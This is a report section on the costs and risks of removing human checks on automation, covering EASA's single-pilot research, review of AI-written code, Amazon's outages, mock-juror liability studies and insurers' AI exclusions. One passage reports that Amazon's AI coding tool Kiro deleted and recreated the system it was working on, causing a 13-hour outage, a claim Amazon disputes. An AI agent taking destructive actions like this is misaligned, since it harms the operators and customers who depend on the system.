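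The Decoder reports that BCG's researchers recommend limiting how many agents one person uses at once, and advise employers not to judge productivity by how intensively people use AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising erodes the skill and familiarity needed in rare emergencies. It proposes, among other things, monitoring how well people oversee the agents. A firm could do this by planting errors and measuring the share each supervisor catches. To set the limit, it could give each supervisor more agents until that share began to fall, then take one or two away.

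## The European study of flying airliners with one pilot at the controls

Commonwealth Bank cut jobs before finding out how much work was left, whereas aviation regulators study the risks first. In June 2025, before any airline had removed a pilot, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published research on what might go wrong if airliners flew for hours with one pilot at the controls instead of two.

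Aircraft manufacturers had approached the agency with two ideas. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots take off and land together, but during the cruise one rests while the other flies alone with extra automation. In single-pilot operations, a possible later step, one person flies the whole way. European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet and on any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats. A pilot may already nap for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies, but the new rest periods would last up to two and a half hours.

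Most cockpit automation does not use machine learning. An autopilot, for example, follows rules that engineers wrote and tested. Some of the proposed additions, such as cameras that judge whether a pilot is drowsy, might use machine learning. The case still belongs in this report because the second pilot checks both the automation and the first pilot's decisions.

### Where the saving would come from

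On the longest flights, airlines carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns sleeping. If one pilot could fly while the other slept, the airline wouldn't need a third. If a pilot cost $200 an hour (an invented figure), removing one from a 12-hour flight would save $2,400, or $840,000 a year for an aircraft that makes 350 such flights.

Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, did not estimate the saving and expected none under present law. The law limits how long pilots can be on duty, and they found no sign that regulators planned to relax those limits for crews who rest in this way. Unless those limits are relaxed, an airline would pay for new equipment and training and still need the third pilot on its longest routes.

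### The workload in an emergency

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. In one exercise, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack, while bad weather closed Lisbon's airport. In the other, one hydraulic system overheated, and a second lost fluid just as the captain sat down again.

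| Median mental workload of the pilot flying (0 to 10) | Before the captain resumed duty | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sick passenger | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Double hydraulic failure | 7.9 | 6.8 |

The hydraulic failure pushed some pilots to their limit. Two of the nine rated their workload at 10, though two others rated it at 0. No crew faced the same failure with both pilots present from the start, so the study can't show how much of the 7.9 came from being alone. The modest fall to 6.8 suggests that the failure itself caused most of the workload. But six captains began helping before the rules of the exercise allowed, which probably made the 7.9 too low. The autopilot kept working throughout, and several pilots said an older aircraft would have been much harder to handle.

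The lone pilot must also decide when to wake the other one. In the medical exercise, four of the nine pilots called the captain after the first or second report from the cabin, and five waited until the heart attack. Those who called early tended to have less to do later, but first officers were reluctant to wake a captain unnecessarily.

Relaxing the legal limits on duty time would create the saving, but it could also make the lone pilot even more reluctant to ask for help. Some pilots feared that airlines would plan flights that could legally reach their destination only if both pilots got their rest, so that interrupting a colleague's rest might force the aircraft to land somewhere else.

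### Mistakes that a second pilot catches

One first officer in the medical exercise turned towards Lisbon without noticing that its airport had closed. He realised his mistake only when the captain returned and he explained the decision, and they chose Faro instead. The detour would have added a few minutes. In eight of the 18 simulator runs, the lone pilot began a diversion before the captain had fully returned to duty, and in four of those the crew later changed the plan. Another pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic warning, and noticed because doing so set off a second alarm.

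Two-pilot crews also make questionable decisions. Three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, although it still worked. By that calculation, only London had a long enough runway, and it was about an hour further away, despite an alert in the aircraft to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether these crews were being cautious or had forgotten a setting.

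Software could probably catch some of these errors cheaply. A program could check the chosen airport against the latest closures, weather and runway lengths. Several pilots asked for a program that would recommend alternatives. Zon and Roelen accept that a computer could check predictable tasks like these, but they found no existing technology or procedure that could replace a second pilot's checks in general.

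### Fatigue and drowsiness

A quiet cruise causes the opposite problem from an emergency. For *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) put five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator early in the morning, after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep. The captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue. For the two who flew alone for the full two and a half hours, average sleepiness rose from 5 to 8.5 on a nine-point scale within 90 minutes. Both were also bored, which is consistent with research on watching for rare events.

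The captains had fewer ways to stay alert than on a real flight. They could not have coffee or food during the session, and some avoided moving or calling the cabin in case they woke their colleague. The experiment also had no comparison group in which both pilots stayed awake, so some of the sleepiness may have come from the short night. But pilots often fly tired. In a survey for the same research programme, with 6,645 complete responses, fatigue was the form of impairment pilots mentioned most.

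### How long a sleeping pilot takes to become useful

People who have just woken are often groggy and think less clearly for a while, a state called sleep inertia. In *Duration of sleep inertia*, Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues (2023) reviewed 70 studies and found that it lasted from 0 to 35 minutes. Short naps, bright light and caffeine seemed the most promising remedies, but nobody had tested any of them in an aircraft.

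A resting pilot who is needed may therefore take half an hour to be ready. Time set aside for waking up also leaves less time for sleep. In a 150-minute rest period, setting aside 20 minutes leaves 130 for sleep, while setting aside the full 35 would leave 115. The two first officers who had a full rest in the A320 simulator slept for an average of 99 of the 130 minutes.

The A320 experiment also tested the effect of cutting the rest short. In three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. These crews pressed the fire button after an average of 1.0 minutes, compared with 0.9 minutes for the two crews whose first officers had been awake for about an hour. They released the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8.

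That is reassuring, but one of the three woken first officers did not feel fit to act, so his captain did both jobs and checked his own work. Three crews are too few to show how often this would happen. Pilots also practise handling engine fires with a fixed checklist, whereas choosing an airport in bad weather takes more thought.

One safeguard is to make the woken pilot wait before acting. The crews in Munich had a 15-minute rule, which the captains broke in 11 of the 18 runs. The captains had been sitting in a briefing room or coffee bar rather than sleeping, so they had little reason to feel groggy. But many pilots called a fixed wait unrealistic in an emergency, and some wanted to judge for themselves when they were ready. Zon and Roelen caution that people are poor judges of their own sleep inertia.

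If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to put on an oxygen mask. A pilot asleep in a bunk has to wake up, understand what is happening and find the mask in that time. An off-duty pilot on today's long flights faces the same danger, but two colleagues are awake in the cockpit.

### Incapacitation and toilet breaks

Pilots rarely fall seriously ill in flight. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year with a lone pilot, that would mean one or two cases a year across the fleet. Many would not be sudden. In a 1991 survey of airline pilots, stomach and bowel problems accounted for 58% of incapacitations, and a pilot with stomach cramps can usually still call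 for help.

Incapacitation is harder to handle when the pilot cannot call for help or does not realise that anything is wrong. In an older simulator study, fellow pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a subtle incapacitation, and a minute and a half on average. Zon and Roelen treat that as the standard a replacement system must match, and found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Pilots would probably refuse to wear sensors that recorded their heart or brain activity. A button that the pilot must press at intervals, like the devices on some trains, would detect a collapse but could miss confusion.

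A member of the cabin crew could look in on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, it would take seven and a half minutes on average for someone to find out, five times as long as with a colleague in the next seat. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew to make these checks.

This danger already exists for short periods. Dubois, in *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says*, describes a flight that continued on autopilot for about ten minutes while the only pilot in the cockpit was incapacitated. A monitor that woke or summoned the other pilot would therefore be useful even if airlines never reduced their crews.

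Toilet breaks are another obstacle. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average, but the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours. A pilot who could not wait would have to leave the controls to someone who had just woken up. Two-hour rest periods would reduce the problem, but would leave only 100 minutes for sleep after allowing 20 minutes to recover from waking.

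### The agency's decision and the price of the safeguards

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as having two on duty. This is a weaker conclusion than finding it dangerous. The simulator studies were too small to measure accident risk, and the crews flew without most of the equipment that manufacturers want to add. But EASA's usual standard for such a change is safety at least equal to today's, and supporters of the change had to show that they could meet it.

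The agency will now concentrate on rules for more advanced cockpits with two pilots still on duty. It wants evidence from flights with these cockpits before it considers smaller crews. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reports that the agency had already postponed its 2027 target date in January 2025.

Airlines would therefore have to buy much of the equipment years before they could save any wages. The main safeguards would add back different costs:

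| Safeguard | Added cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the lone pilot | Sensors, certification, upkeep and false alarms that interrupt sleep | Subtle incapacitation |
| More automation | Systems to keep the aircraft safe, guide emergency procedures and check decisions | Situations that designers did not foresee |
| Visits by cabin crew | About ten visits per rest period | Delays between visits |
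| A longer recovery period | Less sleep in each rest period | Emergencies that need two people at once |
| Training and briefings | Simulator time and instructors | Pilots who break the rules under pressure |

Zon and Roelen expect the extra training to cost little compared with what airlines already spend. They list the new systems among the most expensive investments but give no prices. In the invented example, removing the third pilot would save $16.8 million over 20 years, which could pay for a lot of equipment on each aircraft. The safeguards might well leave a net saving if regulators relaxed the limits on duty time, but otherwise there would be no gross saving to pay for them.

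Medical rules could reduce the saving further. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), by the North American pilots' union ALPA, names age 60 as a limit for certifying pilots for these flights. An airline with many older captains would then have fewer pilots to assign to them. The union also wants reliable monitoring and new automation in place before any of these flights begin.

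Pilots' unions have an interest in the outcome because smaller crews mean fewer jobs, and their members would also be the ones flying alone. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that they welcomed the delay for reasons of both safety and job security. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) links the agency's pause to union opposition, but the agency's published reasons are the hazards described above. Most of the supporting evidence comes from Dutch and German research centres.

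Manufacturers have the opposite interest, since an aircraft that needs fewer pilots would be worth more to an airline. They argue that today's automation makes long periods with one pilot feasible, and that new systems, procedures and training can make up for the absence of the second. AFM.aero expected Airbus to continue its research. The manufacturers can fairly object that the simulators lacked their new equipment. But Zon and Roelen could not estimate how much that equipment would help, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of how several of the systems would work.

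## AI-written code and the people left to review it

An airline needs a regulator's permission to fly without a second pilot, but most software companies can decide how many people check a change to their code. Many require a colleague to review each change a developer makes. AI tools now write code much faster than developers used to, but reviewers still read at about the same speed.

A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, a bundle of edits with a short description. The reviewer checks that the edits match the description, handle unexpected input, introduce no security holes and fit the rest of the program. The reviewer then asks for corrections or approves the change for merging into the main version. A second person helps because authors tend to see what they meant to write. Review also spreads knowledge of the code, so a company doesn't depend on one employee to understand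 it. When AI has written the code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it closely.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It follows 802 developers at an unnamed business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the tools helped most. The researchers therefore treat the company's gains as an upper bound for the industry.

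Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not explain all of this increase. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimated the gain from AI at about 46%, though other methods gave different figures. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

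The company also had more active developers by the end, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as written by AI | Near 0% | About 90% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
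| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Human work increased, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards, so the number that received a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, though AI reviewed many of those. The last column implies that at most 16% of pull requests were reviewed by neither a person nor AI, and that at least 52% were reviewed by both.

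He and colleagues report that the load per reviewer doubled, based on the ratio of pull requests to reviewers. But a smaller share of pull requests reached a person, so the number each reviewer looked at probably rose by closer to 60%. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, or no reading, and the company's records don't show which.

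AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of correction. The 20% is elapsed time, including hours when the reviewer was asleep or busy with something else, so it doesn't show how much longer reviewers worked.

Thorough review also became slower. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from the first edit to completion. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company reduced overall delays mainly by sending fewer changes through this kind of review, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

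### Whether more errors got through

Developers can undo a faulty change with another pull request, called a revert. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. After adopting AI, a developer made an estimated 1.4 times as many reverts by April 2026, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. If weaker review had let through many more serious errors, the share of reverts should have risen, so this is good evidence that the company avoided a sudden collapse in quality while people reviewed a smaller share of its code.

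Reverts are weaker evidence about less obvious errors, because developers revert a change when somebody notices the problem and undoing the change is easier than repairing it. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while those that added features rose to 2.1 times theirs. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing new ones.

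He and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at what developers did in the week after merging a change. Those who had merged AI-written code were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repair work. But the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change, and they counted only fixes by the same developer. They also couldn't measure outages or how hard the code will be to modify in a few years.

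The study also can't provide an error rate for AI review. Human review thinned as AI review spread, so a flat revert rate could mean that the software caught what people used to catch, or that people had been catching little. A company could find out by planting errors, the method described earlier for testing human checkers.

An AI reviewer can read every line of every change at any hour, and it doesn't get tired as people supervising AI agents do. But a model that misinterpreted the customer's request when writing the code may repeat the error when reviewing it. Using a model from a different AI developer as the reviewer may help, though models trained on similar code could still share some weaknesses.

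### From code to finished software

A company that writes more code doesn't necessarily finish more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated increases about six months after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related edits, and a release is a numbered version that people can use.

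| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,627% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work at the later stages. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort, such as review or design decisions. If the previous stage grows by a factor A and people's effort stays the same, the next stage grows by

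(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the number of pull requests (A = 2) would raise the number of projects by 43%. Putting 1.43 back into the formula gives a 25% increase in releases. Even an unlimited supply of pull requests would raise releases by only 32%, because people would still have to do the rest of the work.

That ceiling is less certain than it looks. The researchers fitted the formula's two parameters to the results for autocomplete, and the formula underestimates the growth in files, commits and pull requests when developers use agents. It also assumes that developers don't spend the time they save writing code on later stages, though they surely do to some extent.

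Review can explain only part of the gap between 179% and 30%. Demirer and colleagues counted pull requests when developers opened them, so a shortage of reviewers would mostly slow work after that point, when testing, planning and release schedules also matter. Many public projects have only one developer, who needs nobody's approval. The comparison also overstates the gap, because the 179% includes agents working alone and the 30% does not. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%. A team that publishes a new version every two weeks can also put twice as many improvements into each one without releasing more often.

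Review limits output only as long as a firm requires it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, merged pull requests per engineer rose to 2.3 times their earlier level, even though the number of reviewers lagged far behind, because many changes no longer waited for a reviewer.

Demand for software may be a tighter limit than the supply of reviewers. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before coding agents spread to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The data don't show whether the extra apps were poor or users had no time to find them. More reviewers would help only with the first problem.

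Much of the work around the code also still needs people. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites research by the AI company Anthropic, which found that AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks in software and mathematics but was automating only about 33%. Those figures date from March 2026, and the second has probably risen since. Demirer, quoted by MIT Sloan, advises managers to look at "where people are spending too much of their time" and apply AI there. In a firm where changes wait days for approval, that would mean using AI for review.

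### The hours that review takes

This example uses invented numbers, because He and colleagues did not measure reviewers' working hours. A company has 40 developers who each submit 20 pull requests a month. Ten of them are senior engineers who each work 160 hours a month and review everything, including one another's work, at 30 minutes per pull request. Then AI doubles everyone's output.

| | Pull requests people review | Review hours per senior engineer | Share of working time |
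|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 800 of 800 | 40 | 25% |
| Output doubles, people review everything | 1,600 of 1,600 | 80 | 50% |
| Output doubles, people review 68% | 1,088 of 1,600 | 54 | 34% |
| Output doubles, people review the riskiest quarter for an hour each | 400 of 1,600 | 40 | 25% |

Reviewing everything takes 400 extra hours a month, or $40,000 if a senior engineer costs $100 an hour. If the other developers cost $75 an hour, the whole team costs $520,000 a month. If the company values output at what it used to pay for it, doubling output adds $520,000 in value, and the extra review uses up only about 8% of that gain. If finished software rose by 30% instead, the gain would be $156,000, and review would use up about a quarter of it.

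AI tools would cost almost as much again. By April 2026, the company in the study was spending $856 a month per developer on one of its coding tools, up from $42 nine months earlier. That is about $19 per pull request, or $34,000 a month for the 40 developers in the example. With 30% more finished software, the company would still be ahead by about $82,000.

The more immediate problem is that the extra hours fall on ten people who already have other work. If the output doubled, reviews would take up half of each senior engineer's month, which may be tolerable, but they would take up the whole month if each one took an hour instead of 30 minutes. The company would then have to train more reviewers, write less code or stop reviewing some of it.

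If people review only 68% of changes, the company saves 256 hours a month compared with reviewing everything, or $50 for each unreviewed change. If a reviewer would have caught a serious error in one of every 100 unreviewed changes, the company saves $5,000 for each serious error it lets through. That saving is worth the risk for an internal tool that a few colleagues use, but not for a payment system.

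Which changes skip review therefore matters more than the percentage that do. He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and keep track of which code people no longer read. The last row of the table follows this approach. Review takes as many hours as it did before AI, because the risky changes take twice as long to review, but the company gets twice the output.

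Some managers would rather keep output steady and employ fewer people. Tate and Yang quote a senior manager at a large multinational who aimed to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. In the example, that would leave only the ten senior engineers. If they used AI to produce the original 800 changes a month, they would still spend 40 hours each on review, and the company would save $360,000 a month in wages before paying for the tools. Review need not cancel that saving, but the company is in danger later, when a senior engineer leaves and no junior staff have learned the system. Tate and Yang warn that less experienced replacements may be more willing to trust AI output and approve it quickly.

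### The reports about Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for a meeting of engineers described a "trend of incidents" in recent months. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and described safeguards for new uses of the technology as not yet fully established. Roytburg, citing the newspaper, reports that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

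Amazon replied that none of the recent incidents had involved AI-written code and only one had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let one user's error spread further than it should have.

The reports also conflict over whether senior engineers had to approve AI-assisted changes. Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* reproduces a version of the Financial Times article that says junior and mid-level engineers "will now require" such approval. Another copy says only that they "require" it, which could describe an existing rule. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false, which would also be accurate if the rule already existed.

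Both sides agree that the outage happened, that Amazon reviewed it with its engineers, and that wrong advice from an AI tool contributed to one incident. Judging by the briefing note the Financial Times saw, somebody at Amazon thought AI-assisted changes were part of a pattern. The claim that AI-written code brought down the website is an inference, and Amazon denies it. No published evidence shows that a missing code review caused any of the incidents.

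The role of job cuts is also unproven. Amazon eliminated about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were dealing with more urgent incidents each day as a result. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. It also told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company provided no data outsiders could check.

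In December 2025, a cost calculator for customers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, was unavailable for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and that it had deleted and recreated the system it was working on. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* (2026) reports that Amazon blamed an engineer's mistake in setting access permissions. Both explanations can be true, since the tool could delete the system only because somebody had given it permission. Amazon afterwards made a colleague's review mandatory for access to live systems.

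A rule that senior engineers must approve every AI-assisted change would take up much of their time at a company where AI writes nine in ten changes. In the example above, the 30 less senior developers would submit about 1,080 such changes a month, and reviewing them would take each senior engineer 54 hours. Amazon's retail technology chief, Dave Treadwell, described a narrower approach in a note to staff that CNBC obtained. He wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes that affect the most critical parts of the shopping site. If one change in ten in the example affected such parts, reviewing those 160 would take each senior engineer eight hours a month.

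If the problem was that one person's error could spread too far, as Amazon says, the company could release each change to a small share of customers first and reverse it automatically when orders drop. This would need even less human time and would limit the damage from bad code whether or not anyone had reviewed it. However, it would miss errors that take weeks to show, such as a slow leak of customers' data.

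## How insurers and courts price a missing human check

The software errors in the previous section mostly caused companies to lose sales and spend time on repairs. When an unchecked decision injures people or takes their money, the organisation may also have to pay compensation and explain to a court why nobody checked the decision. This liability cost is harder to estimate than the other deductions from the gross saving, because large claims are rare and the parties usually settle them privately.

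### How an unchecked error becomes a claim

Removing a reviewer lets more errors through, and some of them lead to claims. In the first section's worked example, 80 extra errors a month got through, or 960 a year. Suppose one in 1,000 of them leads to a claim that costs $100,000. Claims would then average $96,000 a year, or $100 per error, on top of the $100 it costs to fix each one. An insurer that pays out 65 cents of every dollar it collects would charge about $148,000 a year to cover this risk. The firm's net saving would fall from $204,000 a year to about $56,000.

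The firm also loses evidence. In a negligence case, the person suing normally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a record that a qualified person reviewed the file helps the defendant. A firm without reviewers has to defend its testing and monitoring instead. That can work if the firm has data proving that the software makes fewer errors than people did. A careless check may be worse in court than no check, since a log of someone approving 400 files in an hour helps the person suing.

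Software can also repeat one fault across thousands of cases, as happened with Meta's moderation bug. Suppose the same average of 960 errors a year comes from a single fault that occurs once in 50 years and affects 48,000 customers. The average liability cost is still $96,000 a year, but the firm owes $4.8 million at once, or 16 years of its gross saving. If its policy pays at most $1 million, the firm must pay the other $3.8 million itself. The total could be higher, because 48,000 people who have each lost $100 can sue together, while hardly anyone hires a lawyer over $100. Human reviewers can also repeat a mistake if their manual is wrong, but they work more slowly and one of them may object.

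### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Since few real verdicts are available, Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors. The university's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their first experiment, which had more than 1,300 participants and used two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other involved a missed abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment.

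The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the others, AI had helped the radiologist and had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made errors. These are the results that Brown reports for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
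| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Bernstein calls the increase in the last row an "AI penalty". A radiologist who missed something the software had caught was worse off in court than one who had worked without software. The benefit of having AI agree was much smaller, and the difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the defence more. Participants who knew that the AI sometimes missed bleeds were more forgiving of a radiologist who had missed one too, and Bernstein says such figures also make people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict the AI. A hospital that measures its software's errors can therefore use the results in court as well as to decide which scans need a second look.

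A follow-up study in *Nature Health* in March 2026 tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected perceived liability. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about the same missed bleed, which the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice.

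The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the second reading changed only how careful the radiologist appeared. With about 141 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point gap runs from roughly 11 to 33 percentage points. If a hospital expected to pay $1 million whenever it lost such a case, the gap would change its expected payout by $220,000 per trial.

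A second look can take little time if radiologists need it only when they disagree with the software. The safety net in the German screening study worked this way and led to one cancer diagnosis for about every 18 minutes of reading, not counting time spent on consensus conferences and further tests. A hospital would want this safeguard for medical reasons even if it offered no legal protection.

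AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up cannot predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality. Participants read a short account and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Both experiments included a radiologist in every version, so they tested how people judge a weak or strong human check, but not how they judge a scan that no person has read.

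Earlier research also found that following AI advice can be legally safer for doctors than rejecting it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who followed the advice were blamed less than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection. In many countries, judges rely on court-appointed experts instead of juries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested whether the pattern extends to those systems and found that following AI advice can reduce liability.

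This gives doctors a reason to agree with the software even when they think it is wrong. Grayson Baird, who worked on the Brown experiments, told Penn State that doctors have too much to lose by disagreeing, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result. If the arbitrators in the London breast-screening study had deferred to the software for fear of a lawsuit, they would have recalled more than 2,000 healthy women, and hospitals would have been paying for human checks that no longer corrected anything.

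### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to people who take the blame for an automated system's failure although they had little control over it. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

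Elish's cases include the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while trying to understand what was wrong. They made fatal mistakes, but they had spent most of their careers monitoring automation and had to take control at the worst moment, much as Bainbridge had warned. The remote agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin is in a similar position, because Waymo designed the question, the screen and the rule that let the car proceed on one answer.

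The jury experiments partly support Elish, because the AI's failure did little to reduce the blame on the radiologist. When the AI also missed the bleed, half of the participants still sided against the radiologist, about as many as when there was no AI. But a radiologist who ignores a correct alert has more control than Elish's definition assumes, so the 75% who sided against the radiologist in that version may have been assigning ordinary blame for a bad decision.

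Blaming an employee doesn't necessarily save the employer money, because employers are usually liable for their staff's negligence at work. The cost can shift to a reviewer who is a contractor or a doctor with separate malpractice insurance. A hospital could then save money by employing fewer radiologists while the remaining ones paid higher premiums. Radiologists asked to work alone with AI would have good reason to negotiate over who covers claims.

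### Exclusions and new policies

Until recently, many business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers and customers could disagree about whether it was covered. Fenwick, a US law firm, says insurers are now either explicitly covering AI or, more commonly, excluding it.

The most important exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers a business when outsiders sue over injuries, damaged property and certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add form CG 40 47, which removes cover for all of these when they arise from generative AI. A narrower form, CG 40 48, removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A third form applies to liability for products and completed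 work.

Insurers can choose whether to use the exclusion forms. In July 2026, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* quoted Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, saying that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely insurers would apply them. Insurers that ask for permission are interested in excluding AI, but they may still leave the exclusion out of a valued customer's policy after getting it.

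CG 40 48, in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for any personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, with no exception for output that a person has checked. A publisher whose editors read every AI-written article would lose the same cover as one with no editors, though the editors should still reduce the number of lawsuits.

The exclusion also does not apply to much of the automation in this report. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". This clearly includes chatbots but not programs that follow fixed rules, which are not trained on data. Software that scores mammograms is harder to classify, since a lawyer could argue that a score is a response. General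 liability policies also rarely cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan, so many firms that removed human checks never had coverage for the exclusion to remove.

Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted an exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI, intended for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It could affect a consultancy or an accountancy firm far more than the ISO forms would, because such firms mainly insure against professional mistakes. An insurer might use wording that broad to dispute a claim in which AI played only a minor part.

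Firms can buy some of the cover back. The newsletter *ISO Makes AI Excludable* describes AI risks moving out of general liability policies and into cyber insurance, professional insurance for technology companies, and separate AI policies. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched an AI policy in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London. It tests a customer's AI system before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if the system later performs worse than it did in the tests. This arrangement rewards a firm for software that keeps working well, whether or not people check it.

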